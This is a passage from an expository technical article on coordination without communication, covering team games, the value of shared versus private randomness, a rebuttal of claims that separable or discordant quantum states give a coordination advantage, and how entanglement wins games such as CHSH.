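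In some contests, shared randomness does not help. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021) considers two opposed teams whose game already has a saddle point, a pair of strategies from which neither team can gain by deviating alone. Random numbers that are independent of the environment then help neither team. Against the opponent's saddle-point strategy, no plan earns a team more than its saddle-point payoff, so no random mixture of plans does either.

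The shared numbers must also stay secret from the opponent. *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) proves that a random source the opponent can read does not help the team. The opponent can respond to the particular plan each number selects, so the team would do at least as well by always playing whichever of those plans works out best for it.

Farina and *Coordination Capacity* suggest that agents could use a common clock or time stamp to seed a random number generator. This works when nobody is trying to predict the agents' moves. But an opponent who knows the strategy and can read the clock can compute the same numbers, so the agents would need to agree on a secret seed beforehand. Teammates who play repeatedly can sometimes build up a secret from earlier moves that the opponent saw only imperfectly. Gossner and Tomala studied this problem in 2007, and *Playing Games with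 Bounded Entropy* (2017) also takes it up.

### How large the gain can be

Research on teams without a shared coin goes back to *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997). A team-maxmin strategy is the choice of private coins that gives a team its highest guaranteed payoff against a single adversary. Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, describe the 1997 paper's main result as a proof that the adversary always has a response that forms an equilibrium with such a strategy. In the guessing game, all three players toss fair coins in this equilibrium, and the team wins a quarter of the time. The game also has equilibria that are much worse for the team. If both teammates play 0 and the opponent guesses 0, the team always loses, but neither teammate can do better by changing its bit alone.

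*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) measures the benefit of shared randomness by dividing the payoff a team can guarantee with it by the payoff the team can guarantee with only private randomness. This ratio, which the paper calls the price of uncorrelation, is at most $m^{t-1}$ for $t$ teammates with $m$ actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1.

The proof turns any shared strategy into a private one. The first teammate plays each action with the same overall probability as before, and each of the others plays uniformly over the actions it sometimes used in the shared strategy. If the shared strategy chooses a joint action with probability $P$, the first teammate plays its part with probability at least $P$, and each of the others does so with probability at least $1/m$. The joint action therefore occurs with probability at least $P/m^{t-1}$. Because no payoff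 is negative, the guaranteed payoff shrinks by at most a factor of $m^{t-1}$.

The bound is exact for a game in which the team wins only if all its members and the adversary choose the same action. With $m$ actions and $t$ teammates, the team wins with probability $1/m$ if it has shared randomness and $1/m^t$ if it has only private coins. For three teammates and two actions, these probabilities are $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac18$. Brice and colleagues find a value of about 0.278 if each pair of teammates shares a separate source of randomness.

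The difference was much smaller on typical games. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 random games for each combination of team size and number of actions. With two teammates and many actions, the ratio settled at about 1.15, and it stayed close to 1 even with four teammates. But random payoffs seldom require everyone to do the same thing, so these averages are weak evidence about tasks that do. In a more structured family of games, based on firms competing over prices, correlation seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew.

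Schulman and Vazirani show how badly a team can do with private coins when two teams of equal size $k$ face each other. In their example, each player has two actions, and payoffs run from $-1$ for a loss to 1 for a win. A team whose members all choose the same action beats a team whose members do not. If both teams do so, they play matching pennies, and if neither does, they tie. With a shared coin, a team can guarantee an average payoff of 0 even if it commits to a strategy first. With private coins, it can guarantee only $-(1 - 2^{1-k})$, which is $-0.5$ for teams of two and about $-0.998$ for teams of ten.

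### Contests with several moves

In longer games, teammates can still draw a complete joint plan at random before play, which Farina compares to choosing one of several sealed envelopes. Shared randomness simplifies the search for a good strategy in one respect, because linear programming over mixtures of plans can maximise the guaranteed payoff. With private coins, the problem is not convex, and the best probabilities can be irrational. However, the number of shared plans grows exponentially with the size of the game tree, according to *Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (2021). Finding the best mixture is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for all such games is unlikely to exist.

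The problem of outside inputs returns when teammates learn things during play. *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) compares a correlation device, which gives each teammate its part of a joint plan, with a communication device, to which teammates can also report what they have seen. Suppose the team adds a spy who observes the adversary's moves but makes no moves that affect the outcome. The spy adds nothing if the team has only a correlation device, because the other teammates have chosen their plans before the spy sees anything. With a communication device, the spy's reports can reach them in time to change what they do.

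## Do shared quantum states without entanglement add anything?

Agents who share a separable quantum state can produce every joint behaviour that shared random numbers allow, and no others. The state lets them coordinate better than private coins would, but a shared list of coin tosses made before the task works just as well. This needs stating because the April version of Khan's 2026 paper concluded that separable states overcome a classical limit.

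### Khan's model and theorem

Classical agents in Khan's model choose their outcomes by rules $P_k(x_k|y_k)$, where $y_k$ is all that agent $k$ sees of the past. Quantum agents share a state $\rho$ with one part for each of them, and agent $k$ measures its part in a way that may depend on $y_k$ but on nothing else. The joint distribution is then

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \mathrm{tr}\big[\rho\,\big(M^{(1)}_{x_1|y_1} \otimes \cdots \otimes M^{(n)}_{x_n|y_n}\big)\big].$$

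Theorem 1 concerns targets with a latent variable $\lambda$, where the agents' choices would be independent if each agent knew $\lambda$ as well as $y_k$:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_\lambda q(\lambda) \prod_{k=1}^{n} P_k(x_k|y_k,\lambda).$$

According to the theorem, agents can produce such a target by measuring a separable state, even though none of them sees $\lambda$.

The proof needs only one state. Write $|\lambda\rangle\langle\lambda|$ for the density matrix of a system that is certainly in basis state $|\lambda\rangle$, and give every agent a part labelled with the same $\lambda$:

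$$\rho = \sum_\lambda q(\lambda)\, |\lambda\rangle\langle\lambda| \otimes \cdots \otimes |\lambda\rangle\langle\lambda|, \qquad M^{(k)}_{x|y} = \sum_\lambda P_k(x|y,\lambda)\, |\lambda\rangle\langle\lambda|.$$

The matrices $M^{(k)}_{x|y}$ form a valid measurement because the probabilities $P_k(x|y,\lambda)$ are nonnegative and sum to 1 over $x$. If the label is $\lambda$, agent $k$ gets outcome $x_k$ with probability $P_k(x_k|y_k,\lambda)$. Averaging over the labels gives the target.

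For Khan's two-bit target, in which 01 and 10 each occur half the time, an even simpler state will do:

$$\rho = \tfrac12\, |0\rangle\langle 0| \otimes |1\rangle\langle 1| + \tfrac12\, |1\rangle\langle 1| \otimes |0\rangle\langle 0|.$$

Both agents measure in the standard basis and output their results. Their bits always differ, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Agents with only private coins cannot achieve this.

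Theorem 1 is correct, but it compares the quantum agents with classical agents who have only private randomness. The April version had a second theorem, about a property of quantum states called discord, and presented both as cases where quantum systems do what classical ones cannot. The revised version drops the discord theorem and says that classical shared randomness can generate the distributions, which removes the claim of a quantum advantage.

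### Why every separable state is a list of random numbers

In the proof of Theorem 1, an agent who measures its part in the standard basis finds $\lambda$. The part was already in $|\lambda\rangle$, so the measurement does not disturb it. The agent could read $\lambda$ again or copy it, so a slip of paper with $\lambda$ written on it would work equally well.

The same is true of separable states that are not diagonal in any convenient basis. Suppose Alice and Bob share such a state, and let their measurements depend on any inputs $x$ and $y$. Because the trace of a tensor product is the product of the traces,

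$$\mathrm{tr}\Big[\sum_\lambda q(\lambda)\,\rho_A^\lambda \otimes \rho_B^\lambda\,(M_{a|x} \otimes N_{b|y})\Big] = \sum_\lambda q(\lambda)\;\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho_A^\lambda M_{a|x}\big)\;\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho_B^\lambda N_{b|y}\big).$$

The two traces on the right are ordinary probabilities, $p_A(a|x,\lambda)$ and $p_B(b|y,\lambda)$, so the right-hand side is the formula for shared randomness. The same argument holds for more agents, with one factor per agent in the product.

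*Local hidden variable models for entangled quantum states using finite shared randomness* (Bowles, Hirsch and colleagues, 2014) gives this argument and counts the random bits it takes. If each agent's part has $d$ basis states, $\lambda$ needs at most $d^2$ values, or $2\log_2 d$ bits. Two shared bits can therefore replace any separable state of two qubits, whatever measurements the agents later choose. The state for Khan's target needs only one shared bit.

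Agents who share random numbers can also prepare a separable state itself, as well as reproduce the results of measuring it. They draw a shared value $\lambda$ beforehand, and each prepares its own part in the state assigned to that value. *Coordination capacity for classical quantum correlations* (2024) studies how many shared bits several agents need to prepare a separable state without communicating.

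Reinhard Werner introduced separable states in the late 1980s under the name "classically correlated" (*A few algebraic problems in the theory of quantum entanglement*, 2013). In *The type-independent resource theory of local operations and shared randomness* (2019), Schmid, Rosset and Buscemi define a classical resource as anything separated parties can make from shared random numbers and operations on their own systems. Under that definition, the classical states are exactly the separable ones.

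The two-line proof also settles a question that the April version leaves open. Khan notes that all the paper's constructions lead to distributions with a latent variable, and asks whether every separable state does. Every separable state does, because it is by definition a mixture, and the label of the mixture's components is the latent variable.

Entanglement is therefore necessary for doing better than shared randomness. *Quantum Coordination and Nonlocal Games* (2026) likewise traces the difference between classical and quantum coordination to entanglement. But entanglement is not always sufficient. For example, a mixture of the entangled state $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|01\rangle - |10\rangle)$, with weight $\alpha$, and two completely random qubits, with weight $1-\alpha$, is entangled whenever $\alpha$ exceeds $\tfrac13$. Yet Bowles and colleagues show that for $\alpha$ up to about 0.43, about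 3.6 shared random bits reproduce the results of every pair of standard (projective) measurements on this state.

### Is a qubit different from a sealed note?

One reasonable reading of Khan's claim is that the shared state is a correlation device, and Theorem 1 describes what agents can do once they have one. In his model, a rule is local if it uses only $Y_k$, which does not include the latent variable $\lambda$. If an agent looked up $\lambda$ and then chose an action, its rule would not be local. The quantum agents measure the state and the outcome is their action, so they never look up $\lambda$.

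But a sealed note fits the same description. Before the task, someone tosses a coin, writes 0 on one note and 1 on the other, and gives one to each agent. Each agent opens its note on its turn and plays the number on it. If measuring a qubit does not count as seeing more than $Y_k$, it is hard to see why opening a note should.

*When Recall Fails, Discord Remembers* (Khan, 2025) illustrates the idea with a robot in a maze. The robot turns left or right at each of two junctions and earns 1 if the turns differ, but at the second junction it cannot recall its first turn. Khan gives it two qubits in a separable state, and it measures one at each junction. The turns then always differ, and Khan argues that no classical system could achieve this without violating the assumption of imperfect recall.

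But the qubits violate that assumption too. A robot that measures the second qubit and gets "right" can infer that it turned left the first time. A robot with two ordinary memory cells, filled in advance with "left, right" or "right, left", can infer the same when it reads "right" in the second cell. A rule against records that reveal the forgotten move would therefore exclude both robots.

The robot can earn a payoff of 1 every time without either device by following the fixed plan "left, then right". This plan is a pair of independent choices, yet Khan puts the best expected payoff from such choices at 0.5, which is what two fair coins earn.

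The quantum carrier therefore has an advantage only if the rules let agents bring a jointly prepared physical system and count measuring it as part of acting, but count reading a classical record as forbidden observation. Engineers might have practical reasons for such a rule, for instance if a device has spare qubits but no spare classical memory. The advantage would then depend on which hardware is available, since a qubit that is certain to be in either $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$ does the same job as a classical bit.

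Khan nearly concedes this in a footnote, describing the correlations as "pre-established and entirely consistent with locality" and accepting that a classical agent could get the same result by precommitment. A sealed note and a state prepared before the game are both forms of precommitment.

### What about quantum discord?

Both the 2025 paper and the April version of the 2026 paper attribute the agents' success to quantum discord, a property that some separable states have and classical random variables lack. Discord measures how much of the correlation between two systems is lost even with the best measurement on one of them. It depends on the entropy $S$, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a qubit in a definite state such as $|+\rangle$ and 1 bit for a completely random qubit.

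The total correlation between Alice's system and Bob's is their mutual information,

$$I(A{:}B) = S(\rho_A) + S(\rho_B) - S(\rho_{AB}).$$

Now let Bob measure his system. If he gets outcome $j$ with probability $p_j$, Alice's system is left in some state $\rho_{A|j}$. The correlation that his best measurement reveals is

$$J(A|B) = S(\rho_A) - \min_{\text{measurements on } B}\; \sum_j p_j\, S(\rho_{A|j}),$$

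and the discord is the difference, $D(A|B) = I(A{:}B) - J(A|B)$. Measuring Alice's system instead can give a different value. For classical variables the difference is always zero, because looking at a variable does not disturb it.

The disputed example is the state

$$\rho = \tfrac12\, |0\rangle\langle 0| \otimes |+\rangle\langle +| \;+\; \tfrac12\, |1\rangle\langle 1| \otimes |-\rangle\langle -|.$$

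Alice measures in the standard basis, and Bob measures in the $|+\rangle$, $|-\rangle$ basis. All three entropies are 1 bit, so the mutual information is also 1 bit. Khan finds that the discord is zero if Alice's qubit is measured. For Bob's qubit, he uses a measurement in the standard basis. This measurement cannot distinguish $|+\rangle$ from $|-\rangle$, so it gives no information about Alice's qubit, and Khan concludes that the discord is positive.

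But discord is defined using the measurement that maximizes $J(A|B)$. If Bob measures in the $|+\rangle, |-\rangle$ basis, his outcome determines Alice's state exactly, so $J(A|B) = 1$ and the discord is zero in this direction too. The agent in Khan's strategy makes this same measurement.

Two general criteria confirm the result. Dakić, Vedral and Brukner (2010), in *Necessary and sufficient condition for non-zero quantum discord*, explain that a state has no discord with respect to a measured system exactly when it is a mixture in which that system is always in one of a set of mutually orthogonal states. Bob's qubit is always in $|+\rangle$ or $|-\rangle$, which are orthogonal. *The classical-quantum boundary for correlations* (2011), a review of the subject, gives a test based on whether certain matrices commute, meaning that their product is the same in either order. For Bob's qubit, the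 non-zero matrices are $\tfrac12|+\rangle\langle+|$ and $\tfrac12|-\rangle\langle-|$, which commute because their product is zero in either order.

If Bob applies the Hadamard operation to his qubit, the result is two copies of a coin toss. The original state was therefore the same coin toss with one copy in a different basis.

The April version makes a related mistake in a three-stage example, where it infers discord because Bob's local states are not all diagonal in the basis he measures in. This is not sufficient, because the state has discord with respect to Bob's system only if there is no orthonormal basis in which all his local states are diagonal.

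### Genuine discord does not help either

Other separable states do have discord, but the two-line proof applies to them as well. For Khan's target, discord can even be a handicap. Dakić and colleagues give this example:

$$\tfrac14\big(|0\rangle\langle0| \otimes |+\rangle\langle+| + |1\rangle\langle1| \otimes |-\rangle\langle-| + |+\rangle\langle+| \otimes |1\rangle\langle1| + |-\rangle\langle-| \otimes |0\rangle\langle0|\big).$$

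The first two terms are the same as in Khan's state. If Alice and Bob measure as before, those terms give them bits that always differ. The other two terms, which account for half the weight, give independent random bits that differ half the time. Overall, the bits differ with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac34$, compared with 1 for the state without discord. Other measurements can't raise the $\tfrac34$ as long as each agent's bit is a fair coin toss, as the target requires.

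An agent can also create discord by itself. Dakić and colleagues start from two perfectly correlated qubits and let one party replace its two orthogonal states with two that are not orthogonal. Suppose Bob keeps $|0\rangle$ but replaces $|1\rangle$ with $|+\rangle$. The pair now has discord, but Bob can no longer tell his two states apart reliably. His best measurement identifies the right one with probability $\tfrac12(1 + 1/\sqrt2)$, so his and Alice's best chance of coordinating their bits falls from 100% to about 85%.

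### A quantum player against a restricted opponent

*Quantum game players can have advantage without discord* (Wei and Zhang, 2015) describes a game in which a quantum player gains from a state with neither entanglement nor discord. This seems to contradict the equivalence between separable states and shared random numbers, but the limits on what the opponent is allowed to do explain the result.

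Each player ends up with 0, 1 or 2. If the numbers match, the first player wins 2 from the second. Otherwise, the first player pays 1. The players share a state of two three-level systems, each in $|+\rangle$, $|-\rangle$ or $|2\rangle$. The classical player may measure only in the standard basis but may process the result in any way. The quantum player may perform any operation on its system.

If both players measure in the standard basis, all nine pairs of numbers are equally likely and the average payoff is 0. Neither player can improve on this by processing its own result. Now suppose the first player is quantum and measures in the $|+\rangle, |-\rangle, |2\rangle$ basis before choosing a number:

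| Quantum player finds | Probability | Opponent's number | Quantum player's choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert+\rangle$ | 4/9 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 | 1/2 |
| $\lvert-\rangle$ | 2/9 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| $\lvert2\rangle$ | 3/9 | 0, 1 or 2, equally likely | 1 | 0 |

The quantum player's average payoff is $\tfrac49 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac29 \times 2 = \tfrac23$.

A dealer with ordinary cards could reproduce the whole game. The dealer draws a pair of cards marked +, − or 2 with the same probabilities as in the shared state. The second player must put its card through a machine that turns + or − into a random 0 or 1 and leaves 2 unchanged. The first player can read its card directly, so it learns something about the opponent's card and wins $\tfrac23$ on average, as in the quantum game.

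Wei and Zhang show that a player who can measure a shared state in any basis may beat an opponent who can measure it in only one. This advantage comes from the players' unequal measuring abilities, and it does not give two cooperating agents any joint behaviour that they could not produce with shared random numbers.

The role of discord in these games also depends on the number of actions. In the version with two actions, Wei and Zhang prove that a symmetric state without discord gives the quantum player no gain. With a separable state that has discord, the quantum player wins three quarters of the time instead of half. The opponent is again limited to the standard basis.

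### Can a prepared state stand in for reacting to events?

Khan also argues that quantum agents' correlations cannot reproduce fully adaptive dependence on past outcomes that the responding agent cannot tell apart, because these correlations are fixed when the agents prepare the state.

This limit does not exist if the past outcomes are the agents' own actions and the aim is to match a joint distribution, because the agents can draw the whole sequence of actions in advance. In Theorem 1, $\lambda$ is then the complete sequence $(x_1,\dots,x_n)$, and agent $k$ plays the $k$th entry. Every distribution over the agents' actions therefore has the latent-variable form that the theorem requires. The April version's other open question asks which distributions quantum agents can implement, and the same argument shows that they can implement all of them when there are no outside inputs.

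The limit makes a difference if something can happen that the preparation did not determine. Suppose Alice mistakenly plays the opposite of the action assigned to her measurement result with probability $\varepsilon$. Bob's measurement result stays the same, so their bits now coincide with probability $\varepsilon$. If Bob could see Alice's action, he would play the opposite of it. Two procedures can thus produce the same distribution when there are no mistakes and still respond differently to one.

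The same problem arises when outcomes come from the environment, as in the error-correction example in Khan's paper, where separate processors must coordinate their corrections. A state prepared beforehand can make the processors choose the same correction, but it contains no information about an error that occurs later.

Suppose the error $e$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and both processors must apply the correction with the same number. If neither observes anything about the error, the probability $p(a,b)$ of their two choices cannot depend on $e$. They succeed with probability

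$$\tfrac12\, p(0,0) + \tfrac12\, p(1,1) \le \tfrac12.$$

Always applying correction 0 reaches this bound without any shared state. The same bound applies to entangled states, because the formula requires only that the choices be independent of the error.

To do better, the processors need a syndrome, a set of check results that help identify which error has occurred. If each processor sees a different part of the syndrome, those parts are outside inputs. A separable state then only lets the processors choose at random among fixed plans for responding to those inputs. Because the processors share a goal, choosing at random cannot beat the best single plan.

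## How does entanglement achieve what shared randomness cannot?

Agents that share entangled particles can do better than agents that share only random numbers when each uses an outside input to choose a measurement. The simplest example is the CHSH game, named after the physicists John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who published the inequality behind it in 1969.

### The CHSH game

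A referee tosses two fair coins and sends one result, $x$, to Alice and the other, $y$, to Bob. Alice answers with a bit $a$ and Bob with a bit $b$. They win if

$$a \oplus b = x \wedge y.$$

Here $a \oplus b$ is 0 if the two answers match and 1 if they differ, and $x \wedge y$ is 1 only if both inputs are 1. So the answers must differ if both inputs are 1 and match otherwise. Alice and Bob know these rules and can prepare together, but they cannot communicate after the referee sends the inputs.

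Suppose they use a fixed plan, in which Alice answers $a_0$ or $a_1$ depending on her input and Bob answers $b_0$ or $b_1$ depending on his. To win for every pair of inputs, they need

$$a_0 \oplus b_0 = 0, \quad a_0 \oplus b_1 = 0, \quad a_1 \oplus b_0 = 0, \quad a_1 \oplus b_1 = 1.$$

Combining all four left-hand sides with $\oplus$ gives 0 for any plan, because each answer appears twice and cancels. The right-hand sides combine to 1, so at least one equation must fail. The four input pairs are equally likely, so no fixed plan wins more than 3/4 of the time. Always answering 0 reaches that limit. Shared random numbers only mix fixed plans, so the classical value of the game is 3/4.

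Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010), in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*, describe an entangled strategy that does better. Alice and Bob share the Bell state $\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)$. Each angle $\theta$ gives a basis in which an agent can measure its qubit:

$$|\phi_0(\theta)\rangle = \cos\theta\,|0\rangle + \sin\theta\,|1\rangle, \qquad |\phi_1(\theta)\rangle = -\sin\theta\,|0\rangle + \cos\theta\,|1\rangle.$$

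An angle of 0 gives the standard basis, and $\pi/4$ gives the $|+\rangle, |-\rangle$ basis, apart from a sign that does not affect the probabilities. Alice measures at angle 0 if her input is 0 and at $\pi/4$ if it is 1. Bob measures at $\pi/8$ if his input is 0 and at $-\pi/8$ if it is 1. Each answers with their measurement result.

Let $\alpha$ be Alice's angle and $\beta$ Bob's. By the Born rule, the probability that both get 0 is

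$$p(0,0) = \Big|\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(\cos\alpha\cos\beta + \sin\alpha\sin\beta\big)\Big|^2 = \tfrac12\cos^2(\alpha-\beta).$$

The same calculation gives a probability of $\tfrac12\cos^2(\alpha-\beta)$ that both get 1, and $\tfrac12\sin^2(\alpha-\beta)$ for each of the two ways their answers can differ. The answers therefore match with probability $\cos^2(\alpha-\beta)$, which depends only on the angle between the two bases.

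| Alice's input | Bob's input | Angle between bases | Answers must | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.5° | match | cos² 22.5° |
| 0 | 1 | 22.5° | match | cos² 22.5° |
| 1 | 0 | 22.5° | match | cos² 22.5° |
| 1 | 1 | 67.5° | differ | sin² 67.5° = cos² 22.5° |

Whatever the inputs, Alice and Bob win with probability

$$\cos^2(\pi/8) = \frac{2+\sqrt2}{4} \approx 0.854.$$

Boris Tsirelson proved that no quantum strategy can achieve more than this. The gap between the quantum and classical values is $(\sqrt2-1)/4$, or about 0.104. Li, Kikura and colleagues (2026), in *Operational criteria for quantum advantage in latency-constrained nonlocal games*, treat this gap as a standard benchmark for what entanglement adds to coordination without communication. Their classical agents can use shared randomness, so the gap is a quantum advantage in the strict sense.

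### Why a list of prepared answers falls short

To see why shared random numbers cannot imitate this strategy, put the four measurement angles in order:

- −22.5°: Bob with input 1
- 0°: Alice with input 0
- 22.5°: Bob with input 0
- 45°: Alice with input 1

Neighbouring measurements are 22.5° apart and give different results with probability $\sin^2 22.5° \approx 0.146$. The first and last are 67.5° apart and give different results with probability 0.854.

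Now suppose Alice and Bob have drawn all four answers in advance. If $b_1$ and $a_1$ differ, then the answer must change somewhere along the chain $b_1, a_0, b_0, a_1$. So

$$P(b_1 \ne a_1) \le P(b_1 \ne a_0) + P(a_0 \ne b_0) + P(b_0 \ne a_1) \approx 3 \times 0.146 = 0.439.$$

Alice and Bob need neighbouring answers to differ rarely and the end answers to differ often. With prepared answers, the end answers can differ at most three times as often as neighbouring ones, but in the entangled strategy they differ almost six times as often. No joint distribution over the four answers can therefore give the entangled strategy's probabilities for all four pairs.

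John Bell showed in 1964 that quantum mechanics predicts correlations that shared randomness cannot explain. In 1982, Arthur Fine proved that shared randomness can reproduce a behaviour if and only if a single joint distribution covers the answers to every possible input, including inputs that do not arrive in a given round. Given such a distribution, the agents can draw a complete list of answers from it and each take their own part. Conversely, agents with shared randomness can always prepare such a list.

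Entangled agents can do without a joint distribution because each agent makes only one of its possible measurements in a round. Alice's two measurements are incompatible, so no single procedure can give results for both with the right probabilities. If she measures in the standard basis first, her qubit ends up in $|0\rangle$ or $|1\rangle$. Measuring it again at 45° gives either result with equal probability, independent of Bob's result. If she used the first result as her answer to input 0 and the second as her answer to input 1, the team would win only about 68% of the time, which is worse than always answering 0.

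Both agents need incompatible measurements. Suppose Alice's two measurements were compatible, so that she could obtain both $a_0$ and $a_1$ before seeing her input. The probabilities of her results would not depend on Bob's choice of measurement, because quantum behaviours are no-signalling. We could then define

$$p(a_0,a_1,b_0,b_1) = p(a_0,a_1)\; p(b_0|a_0,a_1)\; p(b_1|a_0,a_1).$$

This is a joint distribution with the right probabilities for each pair of answers, even if Bob's own measurements are incompatible. Fine's result then implies that shared random numbers would work just as well as the entangled state.

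An agent who always makes the same measurement is a special case of this. For example, if Alice and Bob always measure in the standard basis, the Bell state only gives them a shared coin toss. They can still use the result differently depending on their inputs, but they cannot win more than 3/4 of the time.

### Why this is not communication

Bob's input affects how Alice's answer is correlated with his, but not how likely she is to answer 0 or 1. Suppose Alice's input is 1. The probabilities of the four pairs of answers are as follows, with Alice's answer first:

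| Bob's input | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | Alice answers 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.427 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.427 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.073 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.073 | 0.5 |

For any angles, Alice's probability of answering 0 is

$$\tfrac12\cos^2(\alpha-\beta) + \tfrac12\sin^2(\alpha-\beta) = \tfrac12.$$

Bob's angle $\beta$ has dropped out, as no-signalling requires.

One bit of communication would help more than the entangled pair. If Alice could send Bob her input $x$, she could always answer 0 and he could answer $x \wedge y$, and they would win every round, whereas with entanglement alone they lose about 15% of the time.

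### A team with four information sets

The proof that classical signals never raise a team's payoff in a Kuhn tree relies on the signals having a joint distribution, which entangled signals need not have. Brandenburger and La Mura constructed a decision problem with four information sets to show that entangled signals can raise the payoff.

Nature sends Ann to information set 1 or 2 and Bob to information set 3 or 4, and all four combinations are equally likely. Neither of them learns where the other is. A single player making both decisions would have imperfect recall, because by Bob's turn it would have forgotten what it saw on Ann's. Ann and Bob each choose Up or Down. Their payoffs involve two positive amounts, a gain $m$ and a larger loss $M$:

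| Ann's set | Bob's set | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −M if both choose Down, otherwise 0 |
| 1 | 4 | −M if both choose Up, otherwise 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −M if both choose Up, otherwise 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +m if both choose Up, otherwise 0 |

With a fixed plan, the team can win $m$ only if it chooses Up at sets 2 and 4. Bob must then choose Down at set 3, or the team loses $M$ when Ann is at set 2. Ann must therefore choose Up at set 1, or the team loses $M$ when Bob is at set 3. But then the team loses $M$ when Ann is at set 1 and Bob is at set 4, because both choose Up. Every plan that can win $m$ is therefore at least as likely to lose $M$. Since $M$ is larger than $m$, the best expected payoff is 0, even with classical signals. The team gets this payoff by choosing Up at set 1 and Down everywhere else.

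For the quantum version, Brandenburger and La Mura use correlations that Lucien Hardy described in 1993. Ann and Bob each hold one particle of an entangled pair, and each measures it in a direction that depends on their information set. The result tells them whether to choose Up or Down. The probabilities are powers of $\Phi = 2/(1+\sqrt5) \approx 0.618$, the inverse of the golden ratio:

| Sets | Both Up | Ann Up, Bob Down | Ann Down, Bob Up | Both Down |
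|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Φ³ | Φ² | Φ² | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 0 | Φ | Φ³ | Φ⁴ |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | Φ³ | Φ | Φ⁴ |
| 2 and 4 | Φ⁵ | Φ⁴ | Φ⁴ | Φ |

All three outcomes that cost $M$ have probability 0. The outcome that pays $m$ has probability $\Phi^5 \approx 0.09$ when Ann is at set 2 and Bob is at set 4, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected payoff is therefore

$$\tfrac14\,\Phi^5\, m \approx 0.0225\,m.$$

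The table also satisfies no-signalling. At set 1, for example, Ann chooses Up with probability $\Phi^3 + \Phi^2$ if Bob is at set 3 and $\Phi$ if he is at set 4. These are equal because $\Phi^2 + \Phi = 1$.

The gain is small, but in the ideal case the team never risks losing $M$, however large $M$ is. If $M$ is less than about $1.53m$, the team can get a higher expected payoff by accepting some risk. With the CHSH measurements, suitably relabelled, the good outcome has probability 0.427 and each bad outcome has probability 0.073. The expected payoff is $\tfrac14(0.427m - 0.220M)$, which approaches $0.052m$ as $M$ approaches $m$.

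Brandenburger and La Mura also show that entanglement adds nothing if the team has perfect recall. A player who remembers all their earlier moves and information could gain from a signal only by learning about nature from it, and the signals are independent of nature.

### Two traders and three assets

Brandenburger and La Mura's other example, based on La Mura's 2005 work, is a trading problem. Ann and Bob trade in markets so far apart that messages between them arrive too late. Even a signal at the speed of light takes about 40 milliseconds to travel between New York and Shanghai, for instance, while an exchange typically accepts a new trade every half millisecond.

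Each trader needs to sell one of three assets, X, Y or Z, and must choose between market 1 and market 2. All nine combinations of assets are equally likely, and neither trader knows what the other has to sell. If they are selling the same asset, they compete, so they lose $M$ in the same market and get 0 in separate markets. If they are selling different assets, they gain $m$ in the same market and get 0 in separate markets. Again, $M$ is larger than $m$.

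Consider first the fixed plans that never lose $M$. For each asset, Bob must choose the opposite market to the one Ann would choose. When they have different assets, they therefore end up in the same market exactly when Ann's plan assigns those two assets to different markets. But Ann has three assets and only two markets, so at least two of her assets share a market. The best she can do is to separate two of the three pairs, for example by selling X and Y in market 1 and Z in market 2. Each pair of assets can occur in two ways, depending on who has which, so the traders gain $m$ in four of the nine cases:

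$$\frac{4}{9}\,m \approx 0.444\,m.$$

Accepting some losses does not help. Over the nine cases, a plan that loses $M$ once or twice gains $m$ at most four times, and a plan that loses $M$ three times gains $m$ at most six times. Since $M$ is larger than $m$, all these plans earn less than $4m$ in total. Classical signals only average over fixed plans, so $4m/9$ is also the best expected payoff with shared randomness.

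With a Bell state, the traders can measure at 0° for X, 60° for Y and 120° for Z. Ann goes to market 1 if she gets 0 and market 2 if she gets 1, and Bob does the reverse. If they have the same asset, they measure at the same angle, so their results match and they go to separate markets. If they have different assets, their angles differ by 60° or 120°, and their results differ with probability $\sin^2 60° = \tfrac34$. They then go to the same market. They have different assets in six of the nine cases, so their expected payoff is

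$$\frac69 \times \frac34 \times m = \frac12\,m.$$

This is 12.5% more than the classical maximum. Prepared answers can separate at most two thirds of the pairs of different assets on average, but the entangled measurements separate three quarters. The payoffs in this example are assumed, not taken from market data.

The classical limit here arises because the corners of a triangle cannot be coloured with two colours so that neighbours always differ. Cleve and colleagues analyse a game based on the same problem for a ring with any odd number $n$ of points. The referee asks each player for the colour of a point. The answers must match if the points are the same and differ if they are neighbours. Classical players win with probability at most $1 - 1/(2n)$, while entangled players can reach $\cos^2(\pi/4n)$. With nine points, classical players lose at least 5.6% of the time, while entangled players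 can reduce this to about 0.8%. In some other games, such as the magic square game, entangled players can win every time.

### Tests in the laboratory

Physicists have tested these correlations since the 1970s. They usually report a number $S$, which comes from the four correlations

$$E_{xy} = P(\text{results match}\,|\,x,y) - P(\text{results differ}\,|\,x,y), \qquad S = E_{00} + E_{01} + E_{10} - E_{11}.$$

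The probability of winning the CHSH game is $\tfrac12 + S/8$. The maximum value of $S$ is 2 with shared randomness and $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$ with entanglement.

Early experiments left two main loopholes open. One is the locality loophole, the possibility that a signal carries one side's input to the other side in time to affect the result there. Experimenters close it by placing the two sides far apart and finishing each measurement before light could carry the other side's input across.

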